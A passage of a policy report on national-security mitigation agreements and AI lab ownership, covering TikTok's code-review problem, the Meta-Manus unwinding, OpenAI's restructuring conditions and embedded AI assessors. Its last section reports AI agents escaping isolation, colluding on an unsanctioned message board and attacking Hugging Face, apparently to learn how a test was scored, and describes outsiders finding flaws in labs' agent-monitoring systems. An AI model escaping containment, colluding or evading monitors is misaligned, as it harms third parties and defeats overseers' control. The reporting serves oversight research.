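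It is also unclear whether officials would have used the power. When the legal ban on TikTok took effect in January 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. In a letter to a company affected by the ban, the department repeated his view that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his national security and foreign policy duties. Trump had just taken office and wanted to arrange a sale, so this is weak evidence about what CFIUS would have done under a signed agreement. Still, shutting down an app that half the country uses is an extreme step, and a company that knows this may not take the threat very seriously.

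### What TikTok did without an agreement

TikTok voluntarily carried out part of the plan under the name Project Texas. It created the US subsidiary and moved the US platform to Oracle's cloud. It told the court that Oracle had full access to its source code, that Oracle and the subsidiary reviewed updates written by ByteDance's other employees, and that the subsidiary approved any decision to promote or demote content in the United States.

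The Justice Department alleged that people in China had still been able to access information about Americans. One example was Lark, the company's internal messaging system. As of at least 2022, it had several search tools that people in China had developed and run, according to a news post copied in techyes' *The DOJ enters its defense of the TikTok ban-or-divest law*. The allegation shows that a company can wall off its main databases and overlook its chat software, which is close to what Ankura found at other companies with sensitive data. It does not show that data leaked through the finished Project Texas, which TikTok was still building in 2022.

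TikTok's witnesses acknowledged that even with every voluntary measure in place, employees of ByteDance subsidiaries, some of them in China, would still develop and maintain the source code.

Project Texas was only a partial trial of the draft agreement. It tested whether TikTok could move its data and code to Oracle, but without a signed agreement, the government had no contractual right to approve managers, order audits or suspend the app if TikTok broke its promises.

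### Why the government said no

The D.C. Circuit summarized the officials' reasons. Some data would still go to China. ByteDance's executives could still direct the US business and would stay in close contact with the people running it. The government also doubted that the US subsidiary's staff would resist an order from ByteDance, even if they knew the Chinese government was behind it.

The government also admitted that it had neither enough visibility into TikTok nor enough resources to monitor compliance, and so could not deter violations. This fits GAO's finding that agencies lacked the staff for regular site visits. An agreement covering daily code updates and data transfers would have needed far more monitoring than most.

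Officials concluded from all this that the agreement would ultimately depend on trusting ByteDance, and they did not trust it. TikTok replied that the design made trust less necessary, because Oracle would hold the data, outsiders would check the code and the government could suspend the app. Whether TikTok was right depends mostly on how well anyone could check the code.

### Two billion lines of code

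David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, said in a sworn declaration that TikTok's code was about two billion lines long. He also relayed Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. Both figures appear in Markey (2026), a letter from Senator Edward Markey to the joint venture that now runs the US app.

Three years is about six times the 180 days in the draft. TikTok's witness said that Oracle could speed up the work with standard industry methods. The government did not contest this, but it doubted that the result would be good enough, based on its technical discussions with Oracle. The two figures may describe reviews of different depth. A three-year review would cover about 1.8 million lines a day, and a 180-day review about 11 million. No team reads code at either speed, so either review would consist mostly of automated scans, with people looking closely at a small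 part.

The code also changes while the reviewers work. TikTok told the court that its global team "continually" develops the recommendation engine and the rest of the platform. Suppose that there are N lines of code, that reviewers can check r lines a day, and that engineers change c lines a day, all of which then need checking. The first complete review takes

N / (r − c) days

At 1.8 million lines a day, reviewing two billion lines would take about three years if nobody changed the code. If engineers changed a million lines a day, or one line in 2,000, the review would take more than six and a half years. If they changed as many lines as the reviewers could check, it would never end. The million is an assumption for illustration. Sensible reviewers would also start with the riskiest code and skip trivial edits. Still, the rate of change can matter more than the size of the code, so a reviewer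 needs some power to slow the updates.

The draft agreement allowed TikTok to be suspended if it deployed unreviewed code. Markey points out that this power would be hard to use if ByteDance hid a malicious change inside an urgent security fix, because the reviewers would have to either release the fix without a proper check or leave users exposed to hackers while they studied it.

### Manipulation that a code review would miss

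Officials also concluded that even if someone could verify every line of code, China "could exert malign influence" through the platform's ordinary commercial features. The tool for promoting videos is an obvious candidate, because TikTok can use the same code to push a new singer or a political message. According to Newman's declaration, a code review could not establish that people would use the platform's features for harmless purposes.

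The app's output might reveal manipulation that its code doesn't. In the Senate debate on the 2024 law, which is also in the U.S. Supreme Court record, Senator Pete Ricketts said that TikTok and Instagram had about the same number of US users, but Instagram had 80 times as many posts about Tiananmen Square and 180 times as many about Hong Kong. He considered this proof that the Chinese Communist Party controlled what TikTok showed.

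These ratios are striking but weak proof, because the two apps may differ in their users' ages, how long people have been posting and how they use hashtags. Post counts also provide little information about what the recommendation engine does with the posts. The government told the court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It did have evidence that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content elsewhere at China's demand, and the judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content for China.

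Analysts lack a baseline showing what TikTok would recommend without interference. If a topic normally makes up 1 percent of recommended videos and somebody raises this to 1.1 percent, an analyst could usually detect the increase by comparing about 160,000 recommendations from before the change with as many from after it. TikTok produces that many almost instantly. But without the baseline, the analyst could not rule out a news event, a new group of users or an honest improvement to the recommendation engine as the cause.

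TikTok called the government's fear of manipulation speculative, and in a sense it was, but even a long monitoring record of good behavior could not have disproved it. The Department of Justice's *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) argued that China would have an incentive to exploit TikTok "in Moments of Extreme Importance". An owner with that strategy would pass every inspection until such a moment came.

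### Why the appeals court deferred

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. The law made it illegal to distribute or host TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok challenged the law under the First Amendment and offered the draft agreement as a less restrictive way to protect national security.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The appeals court asked whether the draft agreement would achieve the government's goals "equally or almost equally effectively" compared with a sale. This is a hard test for any mitigation agreement, because a complete sale removes the foreign owner and an agreement only restrains it.

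TikTok said factual disputes, such as whether Oracle could review the code, needed further proceedings. The judges answered that these were disagreements about judgment, since both sides accepted that Oracle would do the review but differed on whether it would be sufficient. Courts generally respect the executive branch's conclusions on such national security questions, and here officials had spent more than two years negotiating. The judges wrote that they would have reached the same result even if TikTok had been right about every disputed fact.

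So nobody tested in court whether Oracle could find malicious code, or how likely the US subsidiary's staff were to give in to pressure. The ruling shows that the government was entitled to reject the draft, but not that the agreement would have failed, since an agreement could remove most of a risk and still be clearly worse than a sale. If officials had signed the draft, the courts would probably have deferred to that decision too.

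The court also objected that an agreement involving the government in "the daily operations of a major communications platform" would raise First Amendment questions of its own. An AI lab could try a similar argument against a government veto over the release of its models, although it would first have to persuade a court that the veto restricted speech.

### The joint venture of January 2026

In September 2025, President Trump approved a plan to transfer TikTok's US operations to a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture. The deal closed in January 2026. The table shows the ownership shares from an internal TikTok memo of December 2025, as reported by Fortune (2025) and Caixin Global (2025). The 5 percent is the rest of the new investors' half.

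| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, a US private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance's stake is just below the 20 percent threshold at which the 2024 law would treat the venture as controlled by a foreign adversary. ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder, as the research firm Trivium China (2026) points out. The venture has seven directors, most of them American.

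Much of the rest comes from Project Texas. The data stays in Oracle's cloud, and Oracle again has a role in security. Fortune (2026) identifies ownership as the key difference, and notes that the web address where TikTok explained its earlier proposals now leads to the new venture. Adam Presser, the venture's president, submitted a sworn declaration for TikTok in the 2024 case.

Oracle hosts the venture's data, owns 15 percent of the venture and has an executive on its board, according to the announcement Silver Lake published. This makes Oracle's position more awkward than before, because a serious security finding could reduce the value of its own investment. Ordinary third-party monitors depend on the company they monitor for their fees, but they don't normally own part of it. But an owner with a board seat may find it easier to get a problem fixed than an outside contractor would. The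 venture says it also hires outside cybersecurity experts to audit and certify its program.

Trivium China reports that TikTok's existing US companies, rather than the venture, keep the advertising, marketing and e-commerce businesses. These are part of the app's commercial side, where officials had thought manipulation could escape a code review.

### Who controls the algorithm now

ByteDance reportedly keeps the intellectual property in the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture for a fee. The venture says it is retraining, testing and updating the algorithm on data from US users.

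The 2024 law allows a sale only if the President determines that it rules out any "operational relationship" between the US app and its former owner, including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm. Markey, who had opposed the law, considers the license exactly the kind of relationship Congress meant to prohibit. The President determined that the deal qualified. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, his order relies on the US venture's control over the algorithm, the code and content moderation, and on close monitoring of software and data flows.

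Markey asked the venture to disclose whether ByteDance still supplies updates to the code, and the difficulty of reviewing the code depends heavily on the answer. If ByteDance handed over one copy that the venture now maintains by itself, reviewers have a fixed body of foreign code to work through, and the amount that matters shrinks as American engineers replace it. If ByteDance keeps supplying updates, the venture has much the same inspection problem as Oracle had in 2022. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* assumes something like the second case. It argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it alone or stop updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property.

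FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also concludes that Beijing can still influence the app's content. The foundation filed a brief supporting the government in the 2024 case, so it was unlikely to be satisfied with a deal that left ByteDance with a stake and a license. But its objection is the same one the government made in that case.

### What is known about compliance since

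The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from July, gives the fullest official account of the venture's safeguards. It concluded that a 2022 ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied, because ByteDance does not control the venture. In August, Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) told agencies that TikTok "may be used on government devices".

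The government's opinion takes its facts about the safeguards from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. According to that letter, the venture controls sensitive US user data, and rules prohibit ByteDance's staff and systems from accessing it directly. The government's lawyers did not inspect the code or data flows themselves, so the opinion does not independently confirm that the safeguards work. They also acknowledged that different facts could have cast doubt on their reading of the law.

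The public has received less information. Senator Markey complained in May 2026 that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards in its first four months, including when it would finish retraining the algorithm or reviewing the code. He asked whether any data still went to ByteDance and how the venture would handle urgent security fixes. A published report from the venture's outside auditors would be better evidence than the general counsel's letter or the senator's suspicions, particularly if it explained what the auditors had been unable to check.

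### Inspecting software that keeps being retrained

Retraining TikTok's recommendation engine and reviewing its code are safeguards against different problems. A recommendation engine consists partly of code that people wrote and partly of numbers that its models learned from data. Retraining changes the numbers, so it can weaken or remove a bias that ByteDance trained into the models, but a hidden rule in the code that suppresses certain videos would survive. A code review might find that rule but miss a bias in the numbers, because the source code doesn't show what a model has learned.

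It also matters how much the venture retrains. If it trains new models from scratch on only data it trusts, they should retain little from ByteDance's training. If it adjusts the existing models, some of their earlier behavior may persist. Markey asked whether the retraining covers the whole recommendation system, which the phrase "retraining on U.S. user data" does not make clear.

Most of what a general-purpose AI model does depends on its weights, even more than with TikTok's algorithm, so reviewers who read every line of a lab's source code would still not know how the model behaves. They would have to test the model itself, and their results would apply only to the version they tested. An agreement with a lab could adapt the clause on unreviewed code in TikTok's draft by prohibiting the release of any model version the reviewers had not tested, with an immediate penalty for violations.

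Such a clause would soon run into the problem of urgent fixes, because labs also have to patch models and the systems around them when someone finds a dangerous flaw. The agreement could let the lab release an emergency fix before review, as long as the review followed within days and the lab kept the previous version ready to restore. That would work fairly well for a recommendation engine, where a few days of manipulation do limited damage. It would not help if the fix contained a way to copy the model weights, since restoring the old version would not recover the copy.

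## What happened when AI developers changed owner or country

Nobody can recover a copied model, and it is nearly as hard to take back what engineers have learned from a company their employer bought. This became a practical problem in April 2026, when China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents, four months after the deal closed.

Three other recent cases involve conditions on the owners of AI or chip companies. Two US states attached safety conditions to OpenAI's restructuring, the US and Emirati governments obtained security assurances for a Microsoft investment in Abu Dhabi, and Dutch authorities took control of a chipmaker away from its Chinese owner. These cases are examples of what governments can do, but they aren't enough evidence of what governments usually do, because there are only four and deals that cause no dispute rarely become public.

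### Manus moves to Singapore and joins Meta

Manus makes agents that can carry out tasks such as market research and programming with little supervision. Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao founded the company. It started in Wuhan and Beijing, and in July 2025 it announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore, according to Fortune (2026). According to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the law firm O'Melveny, moving the headquarters and core employees dismantled the Chinese operations. Some operations evidently remained in China, since Meta later promised to end them.

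Meta bought Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, at the end of December 2025 for about $2 billion. Xiao was to become a Meta vice president, and about 100 employees were to join the Singapore branch of Meta's AI unit, according to 程 (2026) in *Manus宣布恢复独立运营*. A Meta spokesperson said that no Chinese ownership would continue after the deal (Fortune, 2025). Manus's earlier investors included the Chinese firms Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG.

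Meta's promises resemble what a US agency might have asked for in a mitigation agreement. They addressed American worries about Chinese influence, but not the Chinese government's worry about losing technology and engineers to the United States.

### China orders the deal undone

On January 8, 2026, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said officials would check whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji to Beijing, questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, and then told them they could not leave China. The *Financial Times* reported this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter,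 according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

On April 27, China blocked Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus. The order was one line long, gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law".

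The office that issued the order runs China's closest equivalent to CFIUS. Its powers come from the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since January 2021, which UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* reproduces in English. Under Article 12, if a prohibited deal has already closed, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and "restore the status quo before the investment was implemented". O'Melveny says this was the first time China had used these rules to undo a completed deal.

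The rules cover direct and indirect foreign investment within China, but Manus's parent was a Singapore company. The order avoided this problem by prohibiting the acquisition of the Manus "project" instead of naming a legal entity. O'Melveny takes this as a sign that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than the corporate structure. The NDRC gave no explanation, so its legal reasoning can only be guessed at. The firm also says officials probably chose this law over the others they had mentioned because export controls and data rules could not reverse a change of ownership, and a competition case would have taken longer and required published reasons.

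China could have allowed the deal with conditions. Article 9 permits this if the conditions can remove the security risk and the parties accept them in writing. Article 13 lets officials check compliance through documents and site inspections. If a company breaks the conditions and refuses to correct the breach, officials must order it to divest. On paper, this is a simpler route to divestment than the American one, where CFIUS must first find that no other remedy is adequate.

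The two sides discussed concessions before the ban, including the founders' departure, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. It is not known why the talks failed, but conditions would have been hard to verify because Chinese inspectors would have had to examine an American company's systems, mostly outside China.

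### How Meta and Manus separated

Beijing reportedly gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, but the separation took longer. At the start of June, Meta cut off Manus's staff from its internal data and barred its own employees from using Manus's tools for internal projects, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Meta told employees in an internal memo to move existing projects onto its own systems.

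Returning the shares was awkward because Meta had already paid the investors. The founders first tried to raise about $1 billion for a buyback. In August, Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that some of the former investors had bought the company back for $2 billion. On September 1, Manus announced that it was independent again, still led by its three founders.

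| What the deal had joined | How the parties separated it | What changed or stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Former investors reportedly bought them back | Tencent replaced the US firm Benchmark as the largest shareholder |
| Staff | The founders resumed control, and Manus's staff lost access to Meta's data | Each side kept what it had learned |
| Software | Meta stopped using Manus's tools internally | Links to Instagram and Meta's advertising software still worked in June |
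| User data | Manus deleted some users' data from after the acquisition | Users could back it up first and restore it afterwards |
| Technology | Beijing reportedly required its removal from Meta's systems | Nobody has publicly explained how officials would verify this |

The buyback left Manus with a different ownership structure than it had before the deal. Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part, so the company's leading investor was now Chinese instead of American. Caixin's account of the shareholdings relies on one person close to Manus. 晓静 (2026) pointed out in *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司* that when the company announced its independence, it did not disclose its new ownership or how it had divided intellectual property with Meta. Tencent, which published the article on its own news site, had no obvious reason to make the separation look less complete than it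 was.

In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus told certain customers that it would delete everything they had generated since December 29, 2025, the date of the acquisition. They could back up their data until August 23 and restore it from August 25. Manus said it had to delete the data to comply with regulations "in specific jurisdictions", which it did not name. An outside auditor could check such a deletion fairly easily, because it concerned identifiable accounts over a known period.

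### What nobody can return after a merger

About five months passed between the acquisition and the data barrier. Tom's Hardware's *After spat with Chinese gov't, Meta cuts AI Manus off* argues that no ban can take back what Meta's engineers learned in that time. It noted in June that Meta had not said how it would demonstrate that the technology was gone. The article attributes Manus's value to its model weights and engineering know-how. Know-how was probably the larger part, because Manus built its original agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude.

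For an AI lab that trains its own models, the weights would matter much more. A buyer could delete its copy and let an auditor search its servers, but the auditor could only confirm that no copy remained in the places searched. The lab would also have told its new owner which training methods worked and which had failed. Even without the lab's files, knowing that a method failed can save an engineer months of experiments.

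A barrier between the companies is most useful before they share anything. The Chinese measures forbid the parties to carry out an investment while officials review it, but that helps only if officials hear of the deal in time. Nobody had submitted the Manus deal for review before it closed. CFIUS can impose interim conditions on a completed deal. A rule that kept the two companies' staff and systems apart from the first day would have protected far more in December than the same rule did in June.

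Manus survived the breakup and in October raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Its annualized revenue had reportedly reached about $500 million by June, five times its level when Meta acquired the company. But much of that growth came while Meta owned Manus, and other sellers may not find their old investors willing to pay the full price again. Both points are reasons for caution if regulators elsewhere take the case as proof that they can reverse an AI merger with tolerable damage.

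China also had leverage that a US agency would normally lack. Two of the founders were in China under exit bans, and the Chinese investors who bought the company back have extensive business there. The bans make the case a poor model for a democratic government, even one that wanted the same outcome.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is the main case in which a government attached safety conditions to a domestic change in an AI lab's ownership structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later controlled a for-profit company. OpenAI's first restructuring proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After objections, OpenAI proposed to leave the nonprofit in control and turn the business into a public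 benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

The legal basis was charity law. State attorneys general supervise charities to make sure they use their assets for their stated purpose. Delaware had authority because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and California because it operates there. Neither office needed a foreign buyer or a national security threat to act. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI and dated October 27, records one set of terms. Delaware issued a separate "Statement of No Objection" the next day.

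Together the two documents contain 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring. The ones that matter most for safety are:

- The nonprofit can appoint and remove the directors of the new corporation.
- When they make decisions about safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
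- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can oversee the development of OpenAI's technology and stop the release of a new product.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must be people who do not also sit on the corporation's board.
- OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The power to stop a release goes further than anything in the defense agreements described earlier. BETA's outside directors can refuse visits from the foreign investor, but they cannot stop the company from selling an aircraft. The rule about the mission resembles those directors' duty to put national security first, but it is narrower because it applies only to safety and security decisions. Someone has to decide which decisions those are. How much computing power to devote to safety research, for example, could be treated as an ordinary budget matter.

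The main weakness is that the people applying the conditions are part of OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The condition about separate directors only partly addresses this, because colleagues who sit on both boards can outvote two independent directors. Unlike a CFIUS security director, committee members also don't appear to need a government's approval.

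In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Because the group had opposed the plan, its praise is some evidence that the concessions have substance. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) still considered the most important concession to be the duty to put the mission first in safety decisions.

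Enforcement depends mainly on the attorneys general. They can ask questions, rely on the notices they receive, and go to court if they think OpenAI has broken its commitments or misused charitable assets. Going to court is slower than having an agency order a suspension, and a judge might have to decide whether directors had considered only the mission. Directors rarely write down that they released a model early to please shareholders, so an attorney general would probably need internal messages or a witness to prove it.

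It isn't publicly known whether either attorney general has used the conditions to change a decision at OpenAI. A private question from one of them could delay a release without anyone announcing the reason, so the lack of a known case does not show that the conditions have had no effect. The condition on separate directors, which fell due in October 2026, is the easiest to check because it only requires comparing two lists of names.

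### Microsoft's assurances about G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, for a minority stake and a board seat. An American company was buying into a foreign one, so CFIUS had no role. The US government's leverage came from export controls. G42 wanted data centers with advanced American chips, and exporting those chips to the Emirates required a Commerce Department license.

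Microsoft and G42 gave the US and Emirati governments security assurances in a separate agreement, which Microsoft described as binding and the first of its kind. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The companies have not published the assurances, so most of what outsiders know comes from the people who negotiated them. Microsoft said they cover the responsible development of AI as well as security, but outsiders cannot tell without the text whether the assurances on responsible development include duties that anyone could check.

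Microsoft has an unusual role in enforcement. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in 2024 that the company could impose financial penalties on G42 and pursue them through arbitration in London, which avoids relying on Emirati courts. Microsoft can also see much more of G42's work than a US official could, because it supplies the cloud software. But like Oracle at TikTok, Microsoft would be reporting problems at a company it partly owns, and Smith himself took Microsoft's seat on G42's board.

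By November 2025 Microsoft had obtained licenses to send large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirates, which it credited to its work to meet the licenses' cybersecurity and other conditions. The approvals are evidence that the assurances satisfied US officials, but not strong evidence of how well G42 has complied. The arrangement gives the government longer-lasting leverage than most CFIUS agreements do, because AI companies keep needing newer chips and the government can withhold them long after the original deal has closed.

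### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. Although it is not an AI developer, its case shows how quickly a state can displace a foreign owner when no mitigation agreement is in place.

Two Dutch authorities intervened at Nexperia under different laws. On September 30, 2025, the economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential supplies in an emergency. For up to a year, the minister could block Nexperia from moving assets, technology or staff, or from making other major changes. The next day, at the request of Nexperia's European managers, a specialized company court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder. A few days later, the court appointed an independent director with a deciding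 vote and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee's management.

The court's measures look much like the Pentagon's voting trust, except that Wingtech never agreed to them. The court did not have to find a threat to national security, because Dutch company law lets it intervene when there are good reasons to doubt that a company is being run properly. One concern was that Zhang had a conflict of interest over orders placed with another chip company he owned.

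The owner still had leverage because much of Nexperia's output passes through a plant in southern China for packaging and testing. China blocked exports from that plant within days, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Chinese subsidiary stopped taking instructions from the Dutch headquarters. In November 2025 the minister suspended his order after talks with Beijing. The court's measures remained in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation of the company.

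The Dutch authorities gained control of the headquarters within about a week but lost control of the Chinese plant soon after. An AI lab with staff or data centers in several countries could split in the same way. This could be worse for a lab than for a chipmaker, because a factory without wafers eventually stops producing, while an office with a copy of the model weights and enough computers can keep operating on its own.

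### A domestic buyer

CFIUS does not review an American company's purchase of an American lab, and the authorities that do have a role mostly look at issues other than national security. Competition agencies check whether the deal reduces competition, and securities regulators check whether shareholders got accurate information. When SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, Elon Musk controlled both companies, and there was no obvious foreign acquirer for CFIUS to examine.

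The OpenAI conditions do not fill this gap for other labs. The attorneys general had leverage because a charity controlled the business and needed them not to object. A lab that has always been an ordinary company has no charitable assets to protect, so its founders can sell it without either office's approval on those grounds.

### A lab that moves abroad

China is not known to have issued any order when Manus moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Chinese officials intervened only after an American company bought Manus. They claimed authority because its technology and people had come from China, whereas American origin alone would not give CFIUS authority over a deal.

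China has since strengthened its position with new outbound investment rules, which took effect on July 1, 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that they let regulators block or reverse deals involving technology, talent or data of Chinese origin, wherever the company is incorporated. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* describes "tremendous power" over outbound investment by both companies and individuals. In August, the NDRC published draft measures to align its older procedures with the new rules, according to Allen & Gledhill (2026), a law firm. Such broad rules could stop a lab from leaving, but they also discourage founders from starting one in China and investors from funding it.

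The closest American tool is export control, which can apply to a transfer of technology even when no shares are sold. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Such a control would also have made it easier to classify a lab's work as critical technology, which would have strengthened CFIUS's authority over smaller foreign stakes.

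OpenAI's restructuring produced a modest version of a relocation clause. California's attorney general announced that the company had committed to staying in the state. Like U.S. Steel's promise to stay in Pittsburgh, this commitment could be met by keeping the headquarters in place, so OpenAI could still build its data centers elsewhere.

### Minority stakes and convertible investments

CFIUS can review more small investments than founders sometimes assume. Start-ups often raise money through a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), in which the investor pays now and receives shares later, usually at the next funding round. According to the law firm Blank Rome's guide *Is Your SAFE Transaction Safe from CFIUS?* (2025), CFIUS can treat the investor as if it already held those shares. CFIUS considers how soon the SAFE will convert into shares, whether the investor controls what triggers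 the conversion, and whether the parties can already work out what rights the shares will carry.

CFIUS has also closed a workaround. Some lawyers structured deals so that a foreign investor received its shares immediately but got its board seat or access to technical information only after CFIUS approved. They reasoned that the mandatory filing was due only before the second step. CFIUS now treats the deal as complete on the first day the investor receives any shares, so any mandatory filing is due at least 30 days before that day.

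A foreign fund with a small, passive stake and no formal rights could still influence a lab that hopes the fund will pay for its next data center. The Pentagon can take such dependence into account under its FOCI rules. But CFIUS mostly looks at the rights in the contract, including side letters, so it would have trouble finding an unwritten understanding and even more trouble proving one.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

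A buyer can also get most of what it wants from a lab without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI a few months later. Both companies continued under their own names, with much smaller ambitions. In 2025 Meta bought a large stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its founder.

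The buyers in these deals were American, so the deals did not test CFIUS's powers. If a foreign company tried the same thing, the committee would have to argue that the staff, the license and whatever else changed hands together amounted to a US business. It might succeed, since it makes the first decision on its own jurisdiction and the law covers deals designed to evade review. But people are free to change jobs, and a license that leaves the lab free to use its own models does not look like an acquisition. An early version of the 2018 reform would have let CFIUS review some deals in which a US company supplied technology and support to a foreign one without selling shares. Congress dropped the provision after businesses objected and left such transfers to export controls.

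In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger because the team and its know-how were enough to make up a business. It then cleared the deal on competition grounds. A security regulator could reason the same way, but it would have to act before the staff started work. Otherwise the engineers would already have told their new colleagues most of what they knew, and a court cannot undo that the way it can order a company to return shares or stop using a license.

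## What independent assessors inside AI labs have been able to do

The agreements described so far mostly keep a foreign owner away from technology, and an inspector can check much of that from records. Checking a safety condition takes someone who understands how the lab trains its models and uses them internally. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began to let in such people, known as embedded assessors. The term means independent evaluators with employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, but some of them have received much less access.

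Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested nearly finished models over the internet, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses some of the worst risks, because a lab may use a model internally long before releasing it and much depends on how well the lab monitors its own models. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but several accidents during internal testing in 2026 support the argument.

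### Three weeks inside Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester would probably have missed it.

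METR judged that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in the risk report Anthropic had published about its model at the time. According to 4o4-ai, a website that summarized METR's account, some of the flaws have since been fixed. Anthropic received the full 26-page report that resulted from the assessment, but only some of METR's staff received a copy, and theirs was redacted. Limiting access in this way is sensible protection against attackers, but it also means that Anthropic knew more about the results than most of the evaluator's colleagues, who would normally check the work.

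### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August.

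METR's August report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One of the agents' main motives seemed to be learning how the test was scored. CFIUS has never published as detailed an account of a breach of a mitigation agreement, even the one for which it fined T-Mobile $60 million.

The investigators still worked under tight limits. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also depended on OpenAI for transcripts of the agents under investigation, and had to request a fuller set because the first had gaps. Under these conditions, an investigator can describe what those agents did and wrote, but cannot run experiments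 to test whether they would do it again.

OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate because the victim was another company and the break-in was already public. The next engagement is better evidence of what assessors can find when there is no scandal. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for detecting misbehavior by its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

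At each of the two labs, one or two outsiders found weaknesses within three weeks that the company's own staff had apparently missed. This is probably the best evidence that embedding assessors is useful, because the company can confirm whether a vulnerability works.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too.

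Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can redact any non-public information. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on more limited terms.

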